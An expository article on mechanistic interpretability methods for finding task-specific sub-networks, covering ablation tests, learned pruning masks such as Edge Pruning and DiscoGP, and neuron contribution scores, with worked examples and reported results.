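# Identifying task-specific sub-networks in trained neural networks by pruning and neuron attribution

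## What a task-specific sub-network is and how it is tested

A task-specific sub-network is a set of neurons, weights or connections that a neural network relies on more for one task than for others. The set runs from the network's input to its output, so a signal can in principle travel through it alone. Some researchers look for these sets to understand how a network produces its answers, since a few dozen parts are easier to study than a few hundred thousand. Others want a smaller network that performs the same task with less computation. Papers on language models usually call the set a "circuit", and some authors call it a "pathway" or "subgraph".

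*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a small subgraph that recovers a substantial share of the whole model's performance on a task. The circuit one finds depends on how one draws the graph, selects its edges and measures success.

### The network as a graph

A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that reach it from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

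oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ oᵢ + bⱼ)

Here oⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. A common choice for f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron with a negative sum contributes nothing to later neurons on that input. Training sets the weights, and after that only the activations change from one input to the next.

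Most recent work on sub-networks concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. First its attention heads move information between token positions, and then a block of ordinary neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. The model uses the final list to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

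A network can be treated as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge carries one component's output to another's input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Every component of a transformer adds its output to the same stream, and any later component can take it as input, so edges connect distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

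### Units and scope

A researcher has to decide what counts as a part of the network. A part can be a single weight, a neuron (or channel, one slot in the lists of numbers that components read and write), or a whole attention head or MLP block. Researchers can also select edges, the connections between parts, instead of the parts themselves. The choice greatly changes the size of the search. The five language models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* contain 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

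In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI defined circuits at a fine level of detail. They trained small transformers with most weights held at zero, and treated single neurons and channels as nodes and each nonzero weight as an edge. In one of these models, 12 nodes and 9 edges are enough to decide almost perfectly whether a Python string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Wang and colleagues used coarser parts, describing a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The two groups also count nodes differently. Wang and colleagues treat one head at two token positions as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues keep or delete a node at all positions together.

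Researchers must also choose a sub-network's scope, which may be a single input (the parts that mattered for this sentence), a class (the parts an image classifier needs to recognise cats), or a whole task. Li and Subramani built task circuits from the results for single examples. They took the highest-scoring parts for each of 1,000 examples, then kept the parts that appeared in at least half of those sets. The task circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the parts in an example's set when the parts were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. A task's circuit of neurons can therefore leave out nearly all the neurons that scored highly on a given example.

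### How a task becomes measurable

In these experiments a task is a dataset plus a measure of success. The best-known case is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model reads a sentence that first mentions a trip by Mary and John to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary". Fifteen templates, filled with random names, places and objects, generate the dataset. The main measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 on one sentence makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

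Other tasks are set up the same way. In one that Conmy and colleagues describe, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and its score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to earlier ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should be followed by "are" and the paired input "The parent" by "is".

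Findings about a sub-network hold for the dataset and measure used to identify it. A sub-network found with fifteen sentence templates may or may not handle the same grammar in a novel. Comparing pairs of inputs narrows the claim further. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Comparing the two prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need that equally.

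### Ablation, or taking a part out

To test whether a part of the network matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation and observe how the output changes. They usually choose one of three replacements. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the part's average activation over some dataset. Resampling, which many authors call patching, uses the part's activation on another input, often a minimally edited version of the original.

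Zero is the simplest replacement value and the most arbitrary. Wang and colleagues note that later components may depend on a part's average activation as if it were a bias, so that zeroing the part disrupts them even when it carries no information about the input. They used mean activations instead. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would still encode the repetition, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

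The result of an ablation test can depend on what replaces the neurons' activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for their effect on two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the same 12 activations with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, also did almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, typically differing by 0.12 from an average whose typical size was 2.53. Zeroing reduced the margin because it removed this near-constant output, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons encoded information about specific capitals.

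Replacing an activation deletes information, which is the effect one wants to measure, but the new value can also feed misleading information to later layers. Li and Janson (2024) call this second effect spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce it, they replaced each component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% of the damage from zeroing, 33% of the damage from the mean and 18% of the damage from resampling for the median component. Most of the damage measured by those three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

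Zero ablation is still the right choice when the aim is a sub-network that can run without the rest of the network, because averages and patched values leave a good deal of information in the parts that are supposed to be absent. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, observe that circuits found with patched values typically fail when everything outside them is set to zero. Means and resampled values are safer for identifying which parts carry information about the task.

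### Keeping a set and removing it

Ablation supports two opposite tests. One can keep the chosen set and ablate everything else; if the task survives, the set is sufficient. Or one can ablate the set and keep everything else; if the task fails, the set is necessary. Arora and colleagues put both on a common scale. Let m be the measure of success, M the whole network, C the sub-network and ∅ the network with every node in the graph ablated. Then

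faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the whole network scores 4, the fully ablated network scores 0 and the sub-network alone scores 3, faithfulness is 0.75. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because a score of 0 means that nothing useful for the task remains once the sub-network is removed.

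The two tests can disagree when a network has two identical routes that run side by side, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Suppose neuron 1 feeds neuron 2, neuron 3 feeds neuron 4, and the output is correct if either neuron 2 or neuron 4 is active. Ablating a neuron here means setting it to zero.

| Set | Keep only this set | Remove this set | Verdict |
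|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Task survives | Task survives (3 and 4 do it) | Sufficient, not necessary |
| 1 and 3 | Task fails | Task fails | Necessary, not sufficient |
| 1 alone | Task fails | Task survives | Neither |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Task survives | Task fails | Both |

The last two rows show that removing any single neuron does no harm, and that the set of 1, 2 and 3 passes both tests although it leaves out neuron 4, which is exactly as important as neuron 2. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters, and a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set will keep one route and drop the other. Chen and colleagues show that such a method keeps every part of a chain in which all parts must work, but only one from each group of alternatives.

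Real networks contain such alternatives. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are knocked out.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense, which causes some confusion. In this sense, a set is sufficient if inserting its activations from a successful run restores the right answer on an input where the network otherwise gives a different one. Nothing outside the set is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary network in which a single late neuron passes this test because its activation already reflects all the upstream computation, including that of a head the task requires. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that a component in one small network passed the insertion test, even though the network still answered 57% of the relevant inputs correctly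 after the weights feeding into that component were ablated.

A removal test needs a control, because removing enough components of any kind will lower accuracy. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and count only the extra loss of accuracy as evidence of necessity. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent whether something is alive, applies the same kind of control to edges. It then deletes the circuit and repeats the search on what remains. The second search found no strong backup, which directly answers the objection from the four-neuron example.

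A set that passes both tests may still not be task-specific, because it may be necessary for everything the network does, as the first layer is in most networks. Researchers check this by removing the set and measuring performance on other tasks as well, or by removing the sets found for other tasks and measuring performance on this one.

### Where the idea came from

The two motives for finding sub-networks were present from the start. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky wanted, among other things, to describe a network by a few rules instead of many numbers. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and they removed the least relevant units one by one. In one demonstration, a network learned a rule with a single exception, using one hidden unit for the rule (relevance 1.49) and another for the exception (relevance 0.17).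 Removing the exception's unit would leave a network that could be described in one sentence and was right in 15 of 16 cases. They were also somewhat surprised that removing a hidden unit often did little harm, even without further training.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a network for reading handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories, mainly to reduce its size. They estimated how much setting each of its 2,578 adjustable weights to zero would increase the error, deleted the least important weights and retrained the rest. They could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance. This shows that a network with 40% of the weights can do the task, but because retraining changed the remaining weights, it does not show that the original network was using only those. Hassibi and Stork argued in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*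 (1992) that the method often removes the wrong weights.

Testing every possible set is feasible only on a very small scale. Yavuz did it for groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one case, overwriting all 12 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba, and overwriting just 4 of them had the same effect. A network with 32,000 edges has 2^32,000 subsets of edges, so some shortcut is necessary.

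*Skeletonization* contains early forms of the two main shortcuts, contribution scores and learned masks. Measuring relevance exactly took a full pass through the training data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky attached an imaginary gate to each unit, fixed at 1, and calculated how fast the error would change if the gate began to close. This rate is a contribution score, and methods of this family rank the parts by such scores and keep the highest. To produce a learned mask, one instead lets the gates move and trains them to close wherever the part has little effect on the output. The search that Conmy and colleagues automated lies between the two. It tries removing each edge in turn and makes the removal permanent if the output barely changes.

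Both families select from existing weights, so finding a sub-network that does the task does not show how those weights became useful. In most experiments the network has already learned the task, which may explain why the sub-network works. The search itself may also explain it, because the mask is fitted to examples of the task, and even a large network with random weights contains so many subsets that some may do the task by luck. To separate these explanations, researchers need to run the same search on an untrained network. A designer can also skip the search and assign each task its own part of the network before training.

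## Finding a sub-network by learning which parts to keep

Researchers learn a mask by freezing the weights of a trained network, attaching an adjustable gate to every part they might remove, and training only the gates. The parts whose gates stay open form the sub-network. Gradient descent, which also trained the original network, can adjust millions of gates at once.

### The pruning objective

Suppose a network has n parts, and let the mask m hold a 1 for each part to keep and a 0 for each part to ablate. Write p(x) for the output of the whole network on input x, and pₘ(x) for its output under the mask. The pruning objective is then:

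choose m to minimise the average of D(p(x), pₘ(x)) over the inputs x, subject to (m₁ + … + mₙ)/n ≤ k

D measures how much the two outputs differ, and k is the highest density allowed. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent formula in which D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the masked network gives less probability to outputs to which the whole network gives high probability. A common variant drops the limit on density and adds λ(m₁ + … + mₙ) to the quantity to minimise, where λ is a constant. Each part kept then adds λ to the total, so a part is worth keeping only if removing it would raise D by more than λ.

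Nobody can try every mask, because a network with n parts has 2ⁿ of them. ACDC, the greedy search that Conmy and colleagues automated, avoids this by testing one edge at a time. But Bhaskar and colleagues point out that it misses interactions between edges. They also note that its running time grows with the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, has 3.9 million edges.

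Gradient descent scales better, but it lowers the error by making small changes to numbers, and a mask entry that must be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. Researchers therefore relax the mask, replacing each entry with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the signal of its part, so a gate at 0.9 lets 90% of the signal through. A single backward pass through the network computes the slope of the error with respect to every gate, taking into account how far the other gates have closed. At the end, the researcher rounds the gates to 0 or 1. Gradient descent does not guarantee the best mask, and rounding can damage a good one, so much of the work on this method concerns the design of the gates.

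### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, applied the idea to image classifiers and learned a separate mask for every image. They put one gate on each channel, which in these networks is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it scans the image. For a given image, their method minimises

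−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 Σⱼ zⱼ, with every zⱼ ≥ 0

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to category i, qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place, and zⱼ is the gate on channel j. The left-hand sum is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when q equals p. The right-hand sum is an L1 penalty, which charges each gate in proportion to its size. The correct label appears nowhere, so the gates preserve the network's mistakes as faithfully as its successes.

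The procedure, called Distillation Guided Routing, runs as follows:

1. Run the original network on the image, record p, and set every gate to 1.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each gate, move all gates one step downhill, and clip them to the range from 0 to 10.
3. If the most probable category is still the original one and the loss is the lowest so far, save the gates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 30 steps are complete. If no set of gates ever qualified, reset all of them to 1.
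5. Treat the channels with gates above zero as the critical ones.

At the start q equals p, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first step therefore lowers every gate by the same amount, 0.005. Once the output begins to drift, the cross-entropy starts to counteract the penalty on the gates of channels that affect the output. A channel with no influence on the output is subject only to the penalty, and with the published settings (a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9) its gate reaches zero at about the 29th step. The number of critical channels thus depends on when the procedure stops as well as on the network.

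Wang, Su and colleagues also allowed gates to rise above 1 so that the remaining channels could make up for the missing ones. The method therefore selects channels but can also adjust their strength, and the network might give a different answer with the same channels at their original strength.

The method kept an average of 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. (The paper calls this share "sparsity", but it is the density.) Two greedy baselines kept about 89%. They repeatedly removed the 2% of remaining weights or channels with the smallest magnitudes and stopped as soon as the top category changed, so one badly ranked channel could end the search early. Wang, Su and colleagues found the same pattern in two other classifiers. Their method kept 22.4% of channels in AlexNet and 12.0% in ResNet-50,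 while the best baselines kept 88.1% and 72.3%.

The sub-networks from all the methods were selected to match VGG-16's top-1 accuracy of 70.79% exactly, so that match is not evidence of quality. Selection did not constrain top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct category is among the five most probable predictions. It fell from 89.99% to 88.54% with the learned gates and to about 85% with the baselines.

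The removal test gives better evidence that the critical channels matter. In the full network, Wang, Su and colleagues switched off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, which amount to 0.13% of all channels. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points. When they switched off all the critical channels, it fell nearly to zero.

They also used the gate values as a record of how the network processed an image. Simple classifiers trained on these values could tell ordinary images from adversarial ones, which someone has altered imperceptibly to make the network err. For VGG-16, the best classifier rated a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random ordinary one about 91% of the time. The two kinds of image had similar gates in the early layers, but in the late layers an adversarial image's gates resembled those of the category it was mistaken for.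 Some of that resemblance comes from the method itself, which fits the gates to preserve the network's mistaken answer.

### Gates that close completely

An L1 penalty is larger for a gate at 1 than for a gate at 0.3, so it weakens useful parts along with useless ones and can leave gates at values that mean neither "keep" nor "remove". An L0 penalty, which depends only on the number of open gates, would avoid this, but that number changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient for training.

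Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, solved the problem by making the gates random. At every training step each gate takes a random value, and training adjusts the odds. The chance that a gate is open changes smoothly even though a count does not, so gradient descent can lower the expected number of open gates. Their gate, the hard-concrete gate, works like this:

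u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(r − l) + l))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned quantity is log α, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature β controls how strongly s clusters near 0 and 1. The last line stretches s from (0, 1) to the slightly wider range (l, r), then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1.

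The chance that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−l/r))

Louizos and colleagues used l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and β = 2/3. With these values, a gate with log α = 0 has a sigmoid(⅔ × log 11) = sigmoid(1.6), or about 83%, chance of being non-zero. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in 17% of draws, by symmetry exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%. The chance of a non-zero gate drops to 20% if training lowers log α to −3, and rises to 99% if training raises it to 3. The L0 penalty is the sum of these chances over all gates.

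Louizos and colleagues trained weights and gates together to get smaller networks. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead trained masks over the weights of existing language models to find out what those models had already learned. They checked their method on models with random weights. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, also uses hard-concrete gates.

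A second design, the Gumbel-sigmoid gate, rounds every draw during training. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use it in a method called DiscoGP. With two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, a learned number a and a temperature τ, they compute

s = sigmoid((a − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ)

and set the gate to 1 if s is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The noise follows the same distribution as log u − log(1 − u) in the hard-concrete gate. A gate is open with probability sigmoid(a), which is 50% for a = 0 and 88% for a = 2.

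Rounding has no useful slope, so DiscoGP relies on the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the rounded gate, while the backward pass computes slopes as if the gate were still s. The advantage is that every training step evaluates a network in which each part is either fully present or absent. Louizos and colleagues had considered this option but objected that it gives biased slopes, because the backward pass ignores the rounding.

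Gao and colleagues removed the noise. Their method gives each part a number between −1 and 1, which a step function turns into a 0 or a 1. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step's slope. They also tried hard-concrete gates, which did not beat their own method. They tested only their own models, so this does not show which gate is best in general.

### Masks over weights, nodes and edges

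Three recent methods for transformers differ in what they gate, what they minimise and what they put in place of a removed part.

| Method | Parts with a gate | Terms in the loss | Replacement for a removed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Edges, with extra gates on nodes | KL divergence from the whole model's output; a penalty for missing a target density | Its value on a corrupted input |
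| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Error in reproducing the whole model's answer; how far the leftover network is from guessing; density | Zero |
| Pruning by Gao and colleagues | Neurons and channels | Error on the task; number of nodes kept | Its average over the training text |

Yu and colleagues showed on GPT-2 small that a mask can keep very few weights and still leave the connections between the network's components intact. The following figures are for indirect object identification, where guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy. "Leftover" means the network without the sub-network. Removed parts are set to zero in all tests.

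| Method | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy of sub-network | Accuracy of leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mask only | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC (greedy, edges) | 100% | 28.8% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

The weight mask removed 98% of the weights, but nearly every head and MLP block kept a few and so stayed connected to all the others. This reduces storage but does little to help trace the computation, because there are as many routes to follow as before. An edge mask simplifies the routes but leaves every component with all its weights, including those for other tasks. Gating weights and edges together reduced the number of both without lowering accuracy.

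Edges are harder to gate than nodes. By the time a later component uses the residual stream, the separate contributions to it have merged into one sum. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every earlier output separately and assemble a new input for each component i:

input to i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

Here yⱼ is the output of component j on the real sentence, ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted sentence (one with a different name, for example), and zⱼᵢ is the gate on the edge from j to i. As the gate closes, the corrupted output replaces the real one. Storing all these outputs takes a lot of memory. Edge gates alone also tended to leave too many edges open, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate to each node that can close all its outgoing edges together.

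Edge Pruning controls the size of the sub-network by setting a target for the share of edges removed and penalizing any gap between the target and the actual share. The target rises step by step from zero. The weight of the penalty is adjustable and grows while the gap persists. After training, the method chooses the rounding threshold that leaves the intended number of edges.

On indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small that matched the whole model as closely as ACDC's circuit with 3.2%. Bhaskar and colleagues measured this on sentences not used in the search, whereas earlier studies had searched and tested on the same examples. They also tried the method on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance, and it recovered both exactly. These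 networks have only two and three layers, but few other tests of a circuit method have a known right answer.

### The effect of the replacement value

Yu and colleagues treat ACDC's accuracy of 51.6% in the table as a complete failure, and argue that patched values retain too much information for a fair test. To show this, they compared the signal on each edge for an original sentence with the value that would replace it. On indirect object identification, the average cosine similarity (1 means the signals point in the same direction) was 0.996 when the replacement came from another sentence in the dataset, 0.943 when it was a mean, and about 0.6 for a completely different sentence.

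But two sentences that differ by a single name should produce similar signals. The small remaining difference may be the information about who received the drink, and ACDC searches for the edges that carry this information. It selects edges for a setting in which all other edges still supply ordinary background signals, and the test with zeros removed those signals. The 51.6% therefore shows that ACDC's circuit cannot run alone, but the circuit may still contain the edges that distinguish the two names.

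The components that DiscoGP selects fit this reading. Its edge mask for the task includes every MLP block. It also includes more attention heads in the early layers than the previously described circuit, and fewer in the middle and upper layers. A network that runs alone must do its own general processing of words and grammar, while a patched network gets the results of that processing from the corrupted run. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work overlooked essential parts, which is true if a circuit has to work in isolation.

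More recent work has adopted their stricter test. Chen, Jin and colleagues also set removed edges to zero. They report that learned masks tend to outperform heuristic searches because learning a mask selects all edges jointly, and they name DiscoGP as the method with the best reported results. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP's loss to speech models.

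### Matching the network or solving the task

The methods also differ in which output the mask should preserve. Edge Pruning compares probabilities for every next token. Yu and colleagues consider this too demanding, because a circuit for one task need not keep the model's other abilities. Their method, DiscoGP, therefore minimises only −log pₘ(ŷ), where ŷ is the answer the whole model ranks highest. Gao and colleagues use the correct answer as the target, whether or not the whole model would produce it.

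A mask trained on correct answers may find a sub-network that behaves differently from the full network. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" only described a direct object. They then tested it on sentences like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase describes an indirect object. The model translated 47.0% of them correctly. A mask trained on other sentences of this kind, with their correct translations, produced a sub-network that scored 91.4%. When the phrase described the subject, the full model scored 0% and the sub-network 57.0%.

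These masks kept roughly half to three-quarters of the weights in each layer and changed none of them. The sub-networks are therefore present in the trained model, but they do not describe how it normally translates, since the full model usually gets these sentences wrong. When Kumon and Yanaka erased all information about how words group into phrases from the translation sub-network for indirect objects, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy less. They conclude that the sub-network relies partly on grammatical structure and partly on a solution that does not follow the grammatical rule. The mask itself may also have learned something from the new sentences. Cao, Sanh and Rush found that their masks were much less accurate on random models for two of their tasks, which is evidence against a large effect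 of this kind, though in a different setting.

Requiring a sub-network to match the model's own output rules out one that outperforms the model. But the sub-network can still compute that output differently, even using neurons that were inactive when the full model ran.

The basic objective also allows a mask to keep one of several sufficient routes and ignore the others. DiscoGP addresses this with a completeness term. At each step, it also runs the leftover network, with every gate reversed, and adds a penalty unless that network gives equal probability to all candidate answers. The benefit varies by task. For indirect object identification, the leftover network was at chance with DiscoGP, ACDC and a plain weight mask. On a set of grammatical agreement tasks, the term seems to have helped, because the leftover network scored 26.0% with DiscoGP and 54.6% with ACDC.

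### Cost and scale

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with each method keeping 3.4% of the edges of GPT-2 small. One method, edge attribution patching, ranks edges by their estimated contribution. The divergence from the whole model appears in brackets, and random guessing between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
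|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours (0.92) | 11.3 hours (0.88) | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds (3.47) | 43 seconds (3.66) | 3.4 hours (3.78) |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes (0.25) | 49 minutes (0.22) | 51 minutes (0.20) |

Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so a larger dataset hardly slows it down. With few examples, the scoring method is over a hundred times faster, but its circuits were much less faithful at this density.

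Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". For prompts with an instruction, the method kept 1,041 of 3.9 million edges, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.25%. For prompts with three worked examples, it kept 1,464 edges, and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%. Each search used 32 H100 processors for about 35 hours.

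Comparing accuracy alone makes the circuit look closer to the whole model than it is. The 1,041-edge circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on only 90% of the expressions, and on the rest one of them was right and the other wrong. A thousand edges are also too many to interpret by hand. Bhaskar and colleagues offer a hypothesis about only one small region, in which two attention heads appear to combine the two sides of an "and" or an "or".

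### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues thought small circuits were hard to find in ordinary networks because training spreads each computation over many parts. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit with an average error of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same error in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

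At this size a person can follow the whole computation. The circuit that closes a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The MLP neurons and attention channels in the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

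Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error of the whole network on inputs unlike those used to fit the mask.

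Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable systems. The pruning search is also sensitive to its settings. Gao and colleagues did up to 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, and the early runs usually gave poor results, so the size of a "smallest" circuit partly reflects how long someone searched. After pruning, they rescaled the model's output scores to correct its confidence, and they removed some leftover nodes by hand from the circuits they interpreted. Even so, at every level of error the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest contribution scores.

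## Scoring neurons and connections by their contribution

Researchers can calculate a contribution score for every neuron or connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. This is usually much faster than training a mask, but it scores each part separately, even though the parts of a network work together.

A network with four neurons shows the problem. Neurons with activations h₁ and h₂ feed two further neurons, z₁ and z₂, which determine the output y:

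z₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

z₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

y = z₁ − z₂

On this input, h₁ = h₂ = 1, so z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1 and y = 1. If only one of h₁ and h₂ drops to 0, z₁ falls to 1, z₂ falls to 0 and y is still 1. If both drop to 0, so does y. The output y therefore behaves like "h₁ or h₂", and either neuron alone is enough to keep it at 1. The neuron z₂ behaves like "h₁ and h₂", since it is positive only when both are active.

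### Ablation scores and Taylor scores

The most direct score is the effect of ablating one neuron:

cⱼ = y(all neurons) − y(aⱼ set to 0)

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call the size of this change the neuron's marginal contribution. Measuring it takes one extra forward pass for every neuron. A high score means that the network needs this neuron while all the others are working.

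A neuron that scores 0 can still contribute to the output. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both score 0 for y, although removing both takes y from 1 to 0. For z₂, the scores overstate the neurons' combined contribution. Removing either neuron takes z₂ from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the value of z₂.

The first-order Taylor score estimates the same effect much more cheaply:

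cⱼ ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

The gradient ∂y/∂aⱼ is the slope of the output y with respect to the neuron's activation aⱼ. Multiplying the gradient by aⱼ gives the amount y would fall if it changed linearly as aⱼ went to 0. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons. Mozer and Smolensky's imaginary gates led to the same product in 1989, with the error in place of y, because the slope of the error with respect to a gate fixed at 1 equals the neuron's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation.

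The straight line often approximates the effect of ablation poorly. In the example, a small increase in h₁ raises z₁ and z₂ equally, so the gradient of y is 0 and the Taylor score is 0, the same as the ablation score. But if h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, y is again 1, and ablating h₁ takes it to 0, yet the gradient and Taylor score are still 0. This is because the output has saturated, meaning it rose with h₁ up to a point and then stopped changing.

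### Dividing the output among neurons

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, measures a neuron's effect in every possible combination with the other neurons of its layer. For a layer of n neurons it is

cⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [y(S and j) − y(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of neurons that leaves out j, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and y(S) is the output when only the neurons in S are active. This equals the average effect of adding neuron j when the neurons join one at a time in random order. In the example, whichever of h₁ and h₂ joins first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so each scores 0.5. For z₂ the neuron that joins second makes the difference, and each again scores 0.5. Both pairs of scores now add up to the value they explain.

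An exact calculation needs a run of the network for every subset of the layer, which for 128 neurons means 2¹²⁸ runs. Researchers therefore use integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the way from zero to the actual activations:

cⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aⱼ (at activations αa) dα

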